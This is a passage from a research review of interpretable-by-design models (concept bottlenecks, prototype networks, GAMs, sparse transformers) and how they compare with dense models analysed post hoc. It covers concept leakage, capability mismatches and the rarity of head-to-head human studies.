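| Raven | 0.7 | −1 | Raven | Crow |

The model identifies every bill and every species correctly. Someone inspecting it would conclude that it recognises crows by their black bills, but it uses some other difference that has no name in the model. If a person corrects the raven's black-bill score from 0.7 to 1, the model gets the species wrong.

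*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores ĉ add about the answer y, beyond what the yes-or-no concepts c already provide:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, knowing only that the bill is black leaves one bit of uncertainty, while knowing the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

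Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can happen even when the concepts are trained without reference to the final task. They took a set of handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct answer to both was always no, which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a second network, given only the first network's scores for the two concepts, predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

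It could do so because the scores still varied with the shape of the digit. The "is a four" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images differ. That direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found severe leakage when both parts of a model were trained together. They used the knee X-rays from Koh's study but gave each model only one of the ten concepts. The root-mean-square error in the arthritis grade was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, close to the 0.42 the same kind of model achieved with all ten. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The models must therefore have been passing a good deal of other information through their one concept.

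*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) explains how leakage like this could mislead a doctor. In its example, a model recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Since no concept covers this, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

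### Concepts read from the wrong part of the picture

A concept score can also be accurate without being based on the part of the image that the concept describes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blacked out parts of images and measured how much the concept scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding a bird's tail should change the score for tail colour, but hiding an unrelated part should not. The table shows the average changes for photographs of birds and of everyday scenes. The last three models in the table are newer designs, and the label-free one gets its concepts from a language model instead of human labels.

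| Model | Birds, relevant part hidden | Birds, unrelated part hidden | Scenes, relevant object hidden | Scenes, unrelated object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |

On the bird images, the choice of which part to hide made almost no difference. With the tail blacked out, the model still predicted the tail's colour, apparently by inferring it from the head and body. The newer models' scores changed less whichever part was hidden, so the small changes don't show that these models rely on the relevant part of the image. Only the probabilistic model on everyday scenes reacted several times more strongly when the relevant object was hidden than when something else was.

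Someone debugging the bird model could easily take a correct score for "brown tail" as a sign that the model examined the tail, when it may have recognised the species from the head and inferred the tail colour from that. If so, it would get the concept wrong for a bird with an unusual tail, and the concept layer would not show why.

The labels may be part of the cause. Koh's bird labels are the same across a species, so a model that recognises a crow by its head can label its tail correctly without using the tail. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that chest X-ray models used distinct parts of the image for each concept when the labels described individual images, but nearly the same parts for every concept when all the images in a class shared the same labels. Even with individual labels, some saliency maps highlighted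 areas outside the correct region.

Other saliency studies found similar results for birds. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports a model that predicted the length of a bill that wasn't visible. Earlier experiments showed that saliency maps are unreliable, but Raman's masking test doesn't depend on them.

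Raman and colleagues also tested artificial images of triangles and squares, in which the shape in one position gave no clue about the others. Networks with seven layers identified every shape correctly, yet the researchers could move a shape's concept score by more than 0.9 by altering only the pixels outside it. They searched for the most damaging alterations, so this is a worst case and doesn't measure how often the concept would fail on ordinary images. It does suggest that shared labels aren't the whole explanation.

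### Prototypes that match for hidden reasons

A prototype comes with a picture instead of a name, but the picture can also mislead, because the network's measure of how alike two patches are may differ from a person's.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on bird photographs after heavily compressing those of half the species. People can barely see the marks left by the compression. On compressed test photographs, the networks matched prototypes to places that made sense to a person, such as one bird's head to another's. On uncompressed versions of the same photographs, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell.

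The networks had evidently been using the compression marks, but the prototypes showed only parts of birds, so an analyst checking them for a shortcut would have found nothing wrong. This could easily happen in practice, because photographs from different sources are often compressed differently.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made changes to photographs, too small to see, that caused a prototype of a bird's head to match a bird's stomach while the predicted species stayed correct. This result is less relevant to ordinary debugging because someone has to design the changes.

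In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took ProtoViT, a newer prototype model trained to classify birds, and replaced its prototypes with the most similar patches from photographs of cars. After brief retraining, the best version was 85.7% accurate, compared with 87.2% before the replacement. A second version lost 2.5 percentage points, and its strongest evidence for one bird's species was the resemblance between the bird's eye and a car's headlight. A third lost 6.7 points.

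Anyone inspecting these models would notice the cars. A plausible but wrong picture is more worrying, and the researchers also tested this, using patches from bird species the model had never been trained to recognise. The best version scored 85.6%, and few people would notice anything odd about its prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek point out that nobody could swap a concept bottleneck model's concepts this way, because training ties each concept to labels.

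### Flaws in the parts without names

Some designs deliberately let information bypass the named concepts, because a list of concepts rarely covers everything a task needs. Madsen and colleagues did this in Steerling-8B through its unknown concepts and residual, and hybrid concept bottleneck models do it too.

To see how a flaw can hide there, consider an invented model that grades arthritis:

grade = 2 × (bone spurs) + 1 × (narrowed joint) + r

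Here r comes from an unnamed channel. A patient has neither bone spurs nor a narrowed joint, so the right grade is 0. But the X-ray carries the tag of a hospital that treats many severe cases. The tag makes r equal to 2, and the model gives a grade of 2. A person reading the model can see that the whole grade came from r, but not that r responds to the tag. Both concepts are already correct, so the grade can't be fixed by correcting them. Setting r to zero for every patient would fix this grade but discard any useful information that r provides about other patients.

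*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the best defence of these channels. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 extra unnamed neurons was 73.3% accurate, while a model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the leaky model with an added penalty for wrong answers when all its concepts are set to their true values. It predicted the concepts about as accurately as the other model and benefited more from corrections.

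The model trained with the added penalty also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two training runs of the model without leakage. Without the added penalty, the average overlap was only 2.01.

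These results refute the claim that leakage always spoils corrections, but they are less reassuring for someone looking for a flaw, because the five largest weights don't show what the 500 unnamed neurons do. Those neurons presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts but sets this concern aside because shortcuts affect all deep networks. That reasonably answers the claim that leaky concept models are worse than dense ones, but it doesn't help someone who chose a concept model in order to find shortcuts.

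*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes a score for how heavily a model relies on such a channel, and a way to reduce that reliance during training. An analyst could use the score to tell when the named concepts explain only part of a prediction, but it wouldn't reveal a hospital tag.

Even a model with no side channel has opaque layers below its concepts, like the network that misread C²BM's green digits. Concept models can still contain backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted to change a model's answers.

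### Additive models that disagree

A GAM's plots show exactly what the model computes. But *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found on ten datasets that different training algorithms can produce equally accurate GAMs with quite different plots.

On one dataset, the COMPAS records that Rudin discusses, three GAMs ranked defendants by their risk of reoffending almost equally well, with scores of 0.742 to 0.745. Two of them showed an effect of race, and the third showed almost none.

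At each step, the third algorithm works on the feature that reduces the error most, so it tends to make little use of features whose information is partly available elsewhere. A racial pattern in the data can then enter the predictions through correlated features, such as postcode. The plot for race still describes the model accurately, but someone who checked only that plot would wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial bias.

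Neglecting features can also harm small groups. On census income data, this algorithm's loss was 5.3% higher overall than that of a version that works through every feature in turn, and 19.1% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other".

Another dataset, from intensive care, contained a bug much like the one Kaur and colleagues planted. Someone had filled in missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors tend to skip this test for healthier patients, so the GAMs built from small decision trees showed a sudden drop in risk at exactly 332. A GAM built from smooth curves couldn't represent the drop and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values. An analyst who chose that algorithm would probably have missed the bug.

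Tree-based GAMs can make the opposite mistake. When Chang and colleagues generated data from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models learned a sudden jump near 225, which an analyst might have investigated as a bug. The researchers recommend tree-based GAMs overall, although Caruana, a co-author, helped develop the main one. On simulated data, that model recovered the true curves less well than two other models, scoring 38.1 out of 100 in the worst case, against 52.2 and 53.8. Fitting several kinds of GAM and investigating where their curves differ seems safer than trusting any one of them.

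### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1, producing what researchers call hard concepts. In the crow and raven example, both scores become 1 and the model can do no better than guess. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this effect on two artificial datasets whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded (soft) scores but fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, with rounded ones.

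*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which researchers shuffle the concept labels to make them meaningless. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. Models with hard concepts stayed at or near chance, but a label-free model remained almost as accurate as with the true labels. Giving the label-free model the true value of every concept also sharply lowered its accuracy. Its concept names were therefore a very poor guide to how it worked.

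Hard concepts can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about a set of images. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds that hard models usually perform worse, so some researchers give them side channels, which bring back the problem of the unnamed parts.

Independent training instead fits the final layer to the true concept values, so that layer never learns to use any extra information in the scores. In Margeloiu's one-concept X-ray test, independent models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about what the concepts alone would allow. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that this may be the only version of the design that works as intended. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that independent training also lowers accuracy, since the two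 parts of the model can't adapt to each other. The loss can be large when important concepts are missing. The model that scored 47.6% in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird test was trained independently.

Neither remedy changes which part of the image a model uses to predict a concept. If a model predicts "brown tail" from the head, rounding the score to 1 doesn't make it use the tail. Margeloiu's saliency maps covered the whole bird for independent models too.

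Leakage measures can reveal some of these problems. Parisini and colleagues developed one score for extra information about the answer and another for extra information about other concepts. Together, the scores predicted how models would respond to corrections better than earlier measures did. However, a leakage score shows that a concept carries extra information without identifying it, so the score isn't enough to debug a model. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a sign of missing concepts. If soft concept scores predict the answer much better than hard ones, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, and experts can look for concepts to add.

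A masking test like Raman's is a more direct check, provided someone has marked where each part is. Fixing the problem it reveals is harder. Concept predictors became more reliable on ordinary images when the training data covered more combinations of concepts. On the artificial shapes, none of the attempted fixes (penalising large weights, stopping training early and training on deliberately altered images) solved the problem without reducing accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained ProtoPNet on altered images, which made it more robust but less accurate.

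### Whether dense models hide the same flaws

Few of these studies examined a dense model, so most can't show whether someone with post hoc tools would have done better. Those that did had mixed results. In Wong's study, toxic-comment classifiers had the same bias whether their final layer was sparse or dense, but word clouds showed it more clearly in the sparse version. Chen and colleagues, however, found that people detected the missing-value bug from Kaur's exercise about equally well with a GAM and with SHAP on boosted trees, and often missed it with either.

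In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) tested whether both kinds of model encode an image's background. They used Waterbirds, a dataset where waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. Their concept models used 112 concepts, all describing the appearance of birds rather than the background. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict whether the background was land or water from the model's internal values.

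| Model | Accuracy at predicting the background |
|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 90.1% |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, with concepts from CLIP | 72.8% |
| Concept bottleneck model trained on human labels, with hard concepts | 53.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the concepts of the model trained on human labels contained almost no information about the background. The post-hoc model's concepts contained a good deal, even though none of their 112 names mentions a background. Kim and colleagues suggest that CLIP may have learned to associate waterbirds with water, or that the soft scores leaked information about the background. The two concept models differ in both respects, so the test can't separate these explanations.

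The dense network carried the most information about the background, but the extra classifier, itself a post hoc tool, detected that information easily. An analyst who thought to test for backgrounds could have used the same tool to find it in either the dense network or the post-hoc concept model. The result doesn't show how much each model relied on the background when classifying birds, or whether anyone could have discovered the problem without already knowing what it was.

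## How unequal capability distorts the comparison

Many transparent models in these studies are weaker than the dense models they are compared with. For example, Koh's concept bottleneck models misidentified more birds than the standard model, and Yuksekgonul's conversion of a dense network made it much less accurate on CIFAR-100. A gap like this can make the weaker model look easier to debug or edit even if its readable parts don't help.

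### Why a weaker model can look easier to fix

A weaker model makes more errors, so an analyst has more chances to find one. Some of the extra errors may also be easy to explain, because they are the kind that a better model does not make.

The weaker model's computations may also be simpler. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that training the sparse models on more text lowered their loss but generally made their circuits larger. Stopping training early could therefore produce smaller circuits, but in a worse model.

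A model that starts out worse also has more room to improve. Guide Labs' edits cut Steerling's rate of harmful answers by 51 percentage points, from 80%. A dense model that started at 20% could improve by at most 20 points, however good the editing tools were.

This example uses invented numbers. Analysts give two models the same test and spend equal time analysing each. Suppose the analysts can repair every error they explain without causing new ones.

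| | Transparent model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before repair | 200 | 100 |
| Errors explained and repaired | 60 | 40 |
| Share explained | 30% | 40% |
| Errors after repair | 140 | 60 |

Analysts explained more errors in the transparent model, but a larger share of the errors in the dense one. Someone choosing a model to use would care most about the last row, which gives the errors left after repair. Even without debugging, the dense model would have only 100 errors, fewer than the 140 left in the repaired transparent model. Analysts would have to repair 70% of the transparent model's errors to match the repaired dense model.

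The share of errors explained can also mislead. Suppose the transparent model makes all of the dense model's 100 errors plus 100 that are easier to explain, and analysts explain 50 of the easier errors but only 10 of the shared ones. They have then explained 30% of the transparent model's errors, compared with 40% of the dense model's. On the shared errors alone, the gap is much wider, at 10% compared with 40%. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only inputs that both models get wrong, or by planting a flaw that both models learn.

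### Four ways to match the models

*Equal loss* means that both models predict equally well on average. They can still differ in size, training data and training compute. They may also make different mistakes, but the OpenAI team found that its sparse and dense models had trouble with largely the same tokens, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. Models with equal loss can still differ in skill. The largest Backpack predicted web text about as well as a standalone transformer but did worse on a grammar test.

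*Equal training compute* means that both models use the same number of arithmetic operations in training, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. The models can then differ in loss and in how their developers divide the compute between a larger model and more text. That division affects readability scores. In scaling experiments, Madsen and colleagues found that larger models were better at detecting concepts and at separating known from unknown ones, while more training text mainly improved the match between concepts and their names.

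*Equal size* is ambiguous when most of one model's weights are zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared Drori's sparse and dense models, which have the same architecture, but only about 2% of the sparse model's weights are non-zero. If that figure also holds in the layers they sampled, the sparse model has 200 non-zero weights out of every 10,000, and about 19 of them have a reliable rule. All 10,000 of the dense model's weights are non-zero, and about 150 have a reliable rule. The dense model therefore has more explained weights, but the sparse model has a larger explained share and far fewer unexplained weights (about 181 against 9,850).

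Comparing models that share a backbone and differ in only one part, as with Wong's sparse final layer, shows most clearly what that part does. The models' accuracy can still differ, and the method only suits designs that researchers can add to an existing network.

Studies often combine these ways of matching models. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) used the same backbone for its transparent and dense models and matched their loss to within 1%. The table shows how models were matched in some of the main comparisons.

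| Study | What it matched | What still differed |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Backbone | Final layer, and accuracy by a few points |
| Madsen and colleagues, scaling experiments | Backbone, data and compute | Loss |
| Mack and colleagues | Backbone and loss | Amount of training text |
| *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* | Loss | Training compute |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Loss in one test, width in another | Width in the first, loss in the second |
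| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Drori's models | Architecture and data | Number of non-zero weights |
| Castillo and colleagues | Size and training recipe | Separate steering channel |
| Kaur and colleagues; Hase and Bansal; Arora and colleagues on hotel reviews | Accuracy, approximately | Type of model |
| Basu and colleagues | Size, approximately | Training, and hazards detected at the start |

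### When equal loss handicaps the dense model

Matching on loss can cause the opposite error. If a transparent model learns more slowly, researchers have to match it with a weakened dense model that nobody would choose to use.

The ParityTransformer, designed by Mack and colleagues, is an example of this problem. Before each MLP, it replaces the model's activations with a small number of active features from a large fixed dictionary, so the MLP can use only the information in those features. A formula generates the features' directions when they are needed, so the model doesn't have to store and load them.

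Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer with a dense model plus sparse autoencoders. On three known circuits, changing the model's answer took fewer feature edits in the ParityTransformer. The ParityTransformer also reached a higher peak score for expressing a steered concept (about 0.23 against 0.18) and lost less fluency as the steering grew stronger. The autoencoder features had better description scores (0.859 and 0.891 for two types of autoencoder, against 0.796 for the ParityTransformer).

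The larger ParityTransformer, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on 20 billion tokens, while the dense model it was compared with was trained on only 3 billion. The ParityTransformer also took 1.22 times as long per token on the same hardware, so a developer could have trained the dense model on about 24 billion tokens in the same time.

The short training may have hurt the dense model's features. In another test, Mack and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller ParityTransformer on text in which they had planted a word pair at 1,024 places. They then used its features to search for 100 of the altered documents among 12,800 clean ones. The features generally worked better in a version trained on 20 billion tokens than in one trained on 10 billion. If sparse autoencoders also benefit from a better-trained model, some of the ParityTransformer's lead in editing and steering may come from its longer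 training.

Korznikov and colleagues provide a partial check because they trained all their models for the same number of steps. Their sparse model's neuron descriptions were 26 points more accurate than those of a dense model with equal loss, but only 20 points more accurate than those of one with equal width. A third dense model, the narrowest and weakest of the three, had the least accurate descriptions, at 56.5%. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and width may matter more than ability here.

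This points in the opposite direction from OpenAI's finding that longer training enlarges circuits. Weaker models seem to score better on some measures and worse on others, so researchers can't correct every score in the same direction. They could compare each transparent model with two dense ones. Comparing at equal loss would show whether the transparent design is easier to debug at a given level of ability, and comparing at equal compute would show whether a developer should choose it.

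Another option is to keep the stronger dense model and use the transparent one as a tool. Hewitt and colleagues did this by editing a small Backpack model and adding the effect of that edit to GPT-J.

### How the cost changes with scale

The main evidence that transparency can stay cheap comes from Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in blanks, each with and without Steerling's concept module. They used four levels of training compute for each, spanning about three orders of magnitude overall, and tried four to six model sizes at each level. They then fitted a curve to the best loss L at each level of compute C:

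L = a × C^α

Loss falls faster when α is more negative. Adding the concept module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for the left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the others. The paper calls this a small, fixed offset. Madsen and colleagues describe the curves as having "the same slope and a small constant gap" in a summary on the company's website.

The fitted slopes differ slightly, however. Ten times the compute reduces the left-to-right model's loss by about 15% with the concept module and 13% without it. If this trend continued, the transparent model would eventually overtake the dense one, though Madsen and colleagues don't claim that it would.

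The transparent models' scaling curve is steeper because the smallest ones start with a handicap that shrinks as they grow. The concept list is the same size in every model, so the concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of the module and roughly quadruples the rest. The results are good evidence that the capability gap doesn't grow over the range tested, but they leave its size at larger scales uncertain.

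Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models, not with a version that lacks the concept module, so its results can't settle this question. Predictions based on the small models were fairly accurate for its loss, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72, but some problems appeared only at full size. For example, a schedule for hiding words during training had looked slightly better in small trials, then helped cause a fall of about a quarter in the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The team had to correct this with further training. The compute figures also include only training the model, not labelling more than a trillion tokens with concepts.

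OpenAI estimates that its weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that the fastest circuits on a modern AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a matrix with a few non-zero weights scattered through it doesn't fit that pattern. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also uses a lot of compute because the method still calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets to zero.

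Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between loss and circuit size than smaller ones. But the OpenAI researchers had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes this as a challenge. The researchers think better software could make sparse models considerably more efficient, and they hope to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3. They don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier.

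Korznikov and colleagues measured the cost in neurons. They trained 35 small models and fitted this law:

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width of the MLP relative to the rest of the model, and K is the number of neurons active at once. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. That widening is modest compared with what going from dense to sparse required, since the sparse model had eight times as many neurons as the dense model with equal loss. Widening also has limits, because 22.9% of the neurons in the widest and sparsest model almost never became active. All 35 models have just five layers and were trained only on children's stories, so the law may not hold for larger models.

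These findings fit together because the designs restrict different parts of the model, and the researchers measured different costs.

| Design | Restricted part | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept module | The last step before the output | A small offset in loss at equal compute |
| Sparse Transformer | Active neurons in each MLP | Eight times as many neurons for equal loss |
| ParityTransformer | The input to each MLP | 8 to 14 times the training cost for similar ability |
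| Weight-sparse transformer | Nearly every weight | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for similar ability |

Steerling adds a readable step at the end of an almost unchanged transformer, so it keeps the efficiency of dense training but leaves most of the computation opaque. OpenAI's method makes every layer sparse, which makes every layer less efficient to train. Larger sparse models achieve a better trade-off between loss and circuit size, but they may still take a great deal of compute to train, because that trade-off doesn't include training compute.

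The ParityTransformer needed 9.4 times as many tokens as a dense model at 205 million parameters and 6.7 times as many at 1.3 billion. This ratio may fall with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### How far behind the largest transparent model is

Steerling-8B is the largest transparent language model in these comparisons. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Guide Labs uses these averages to say that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

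It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, which used about twice its compute. Like it, LLaDA 8B writes by filling in blanks, but LLaDA used about twice the compute and scored 61.8%. The models learned from different data, so none of these gaps shows how much the concept module lowers the score.

The gap is wider after instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests. On a partly different set of six tests, Steerling averaged 33.6%, about 26% below the five peers' average of 45.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, it scored 29.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

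Those peers are small models from 2023 to early 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. The leading models answer most GPQA questions correctly, while Steerling barely beats guessing. Analysts can still use Steerling to study simple faults that models of any size might share. But they can't use it to study how a much more capable model fails at tasks Steerling can't do, such as a software project that takes a skilled person a full day.

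## Why the two research traditions rarely test against each other

Most researchers don't test their explanations with people, and those who do usually test explanations from only one tradition. For the few who compare the two, differences in the models' capability make the results hard to interpret.

### How often anyone tests an explanation with people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method. The team read those 253 and found that 128 reported a study with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

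The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts. It also looked for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. Suh and colleagues point out that even a share ten times as high would be only 7%.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports a much higher figure, with user studies in 22% of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a way to explain a model. Only 23% of those papers, or about 16, involved experts in the relevant field in their user studies. A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence. Numerical evaluation became slightly more common over the period, while the share of papers with a user study stayed near 20%.

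Neither review counts head-to-head comparisons, which must be even rarer. Suh and colleagues found that many of the studies with people only asked whether a method was explainable, or compared it with a clearly worse explanation.

One cause, documented in both reviews, is that some authors skip the evaluation because they consider their model interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg, cited in the 2022 review, reply that such models should meet the same standards as post hoc methods. The HIVE experiments support this view, since people sometimes found BagNet's exact heat maps harder to use than GradCAM's approximate ones.

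### Measures that fit only one side

Researchers who do evaluate their methods mostly use proxy scores. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) found this pattern across eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025. It also found that papers use the same name for different measures and different names for the same measure.

Surveys of the two traditions describe similar problems. In their review of transparent language models, Gao and colleagues say that evaluations rely mainly on properties such as sparsity and modularity, which don't reliably show whether people can understand a model.

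*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of sparse autoencoders. It distinguishes four kinds of success that researchers often treat as one: recovering the right features, describing them correctly, identifying what the model computes, and helping with a task. An autoencoder can succeed at one and fail at another.

Even studies of the same tool are hard to compare. In one study that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, classifiers built on sparse features did well against a dense baseline that used only the last token's activations. In another, the sparse features lost some of their apparent advantage once the dense baseline could combine information from the whole text. The studies also differed in other ways, so the baseline may not fully explain the disagreement.

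The two traditions are harder to compare because each one's usual measures often don't apply to the other. Builders of concept bottleneck models report how accurately the model predicts its concepts, but a dense model has no named concepts to score unless someone adds a probe. Users of sparse autoencoders report how well the autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations, a step that isn't needed to read a concept bottleneck model.

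This is why comparing published scores can't settle the question. A joint test is still possible, and it would count flaws found or fixed instead.

### Two reactions against saliency maps

Part of the explanation may be historical. In the late 2010s, explaining an image classifier mostly meant drawing a saliency map. Among the critics of these maps, Rudin wanted to replace opaque networks with models that people could read, while Chris Olah wanted to work out how the networks' neurons and weights produced their behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) credits Olah with coining the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods.

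Rudin and Olah could therefore each argue for their approach by criticising saliency maps, without testing it against the other's. This is a plausible but undocumented reason for the lack of joint tests.

Saphra and Wiegreffe document a different split, between two groups that both mostly analyse language models after training. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the insides of such models since about 2016 and had their own workshop by 2018. Olah's line of research moved from images to language in 2021 and attracted people from outside NLP, many of whom worried that AI could threaten human survival.

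Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some argued against publishing, in case their findings helped people build more dangerous AI. Researchers in the older group complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods. The two groups overlooked each other's work even though their methods were similar, so it is not surprising that neither tested its methods against GAMs or part-prototype networks.

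The two traditions are less separate now. Julius Adebayo, who tested saliency maps on planted bugs, later helped build Steerling-8B, and OpenAI's researchers compared sparse and dense models in the same paper. But neither team gave analysts a transparent model and a dense one and asked them to find the same flaw in both, so the cultural split can't be the only reason such tests are rare.

### Training costs, separate tasks and familiar rivals

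Researchers can download a dense model to analyse, but they often have to train a transparent model before they can study it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls the need to train new models from scratch a "critical disadvantage" of its method.

Training compute probably matters most for language models. GAMs take little compute to train, which may be why several of the closest comparisons use them. Compute is a weaker explanation for image classifiers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, for example, already had the dense networks their concept bottleneck models were built on, but didn't include those networks in their user study.

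The two approaches can also be hard to compare in one experiment. Yan and colleagues mostly compared tools that replace a single part of a dense model, but sparse training produces a whole new model. So they could include a sparse-trained model only in an experiment that replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small.

That experiment is a rare direct comparison of the two traditions, but it measured circuit size, and the researchers were testing their own method. Across their experiments, that method used less than 1% as much data as the methods that required training.

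More often, the two sides demonstrate their successes on different problems. Lee and colleagues give two examples of interpretability fixing a model's errors. One is Koh's knee X-ray model, which improved when its concepts were corrected. The other is Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders that helped a language model handle regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. These results don't show which approach is better, because one comes from an X-ray task and the other from a coding task.

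Researchers also tend to compare their methods with others from their own field. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) documents this habit in research on stopping models from using spurious correlations. Several communities work on the problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. Papers that introduce a method usually compare it with only a few others, and datasets and training procedures differ between papers.

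Delzer and Bender responded by testing five repair methods, three of which used explanation tools, on the same flawed image classifiers, with little training data and very strong spurious correlations. The explanation-based methods generally worked better, and the most consistent was one that adds altered images to the training data. Bender had helped introduce that method in 2023.

The study is useful evidence that explanations can help with repairs, and it shows that researchers can bring separate communities into one test. But all five methods repaired dense classifiers, and the study didn't include a concept bottleneck model or a part-prototype network.

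*Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, says that tests with real users and tasks provide strong evidence but take a lot of resources. Chen and colleagues add that a typical user study covers only a few explanation methods, which researchers often choose because they are popular.

Cost helps explain why there are so few human studies, but not why most of them stay within one tradition. HIVE tested both kinds of explanation with 950 online workers. Recruiting as many doctors or engineers, whose debugging matters most in practice, would be much harder.

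### Whether the approaches answer different needs

There is also a principled objection to these comparisons, which is that many people need to debug a model that already exists. Learning that a different design would have been easier to inspect doesn't help a hospital debug the dense X-ray classifier it has already bought. The same problem arises with the most capable language models, which OpenAI's researchers don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match. People working with these existing models need to know which post hoc tool works best.

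Yang argues from the other side that post hoc tools can't meet an important need. Before an AI agent takes an action such as making a payment, people may have to inspect and correct its computation. Yang considers large sparse autoencoders too inefficient to run inside deployed models. Methods that need less computation can edit a dense model in advance, but Yang says each handles only one type of behaviour and depends on labelled data. A joint test could show how much these limits matter, but Yang doesn't report one.

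Gao and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers can use post hoc tools to check whether a transparent model works as its design implies, and a transparent design can make the tools' explanations more accurate.

These are good reasons to study both approaches, but a hospital choosing an X-ray classifier or a developer deciding what to train next still needs to compare them.

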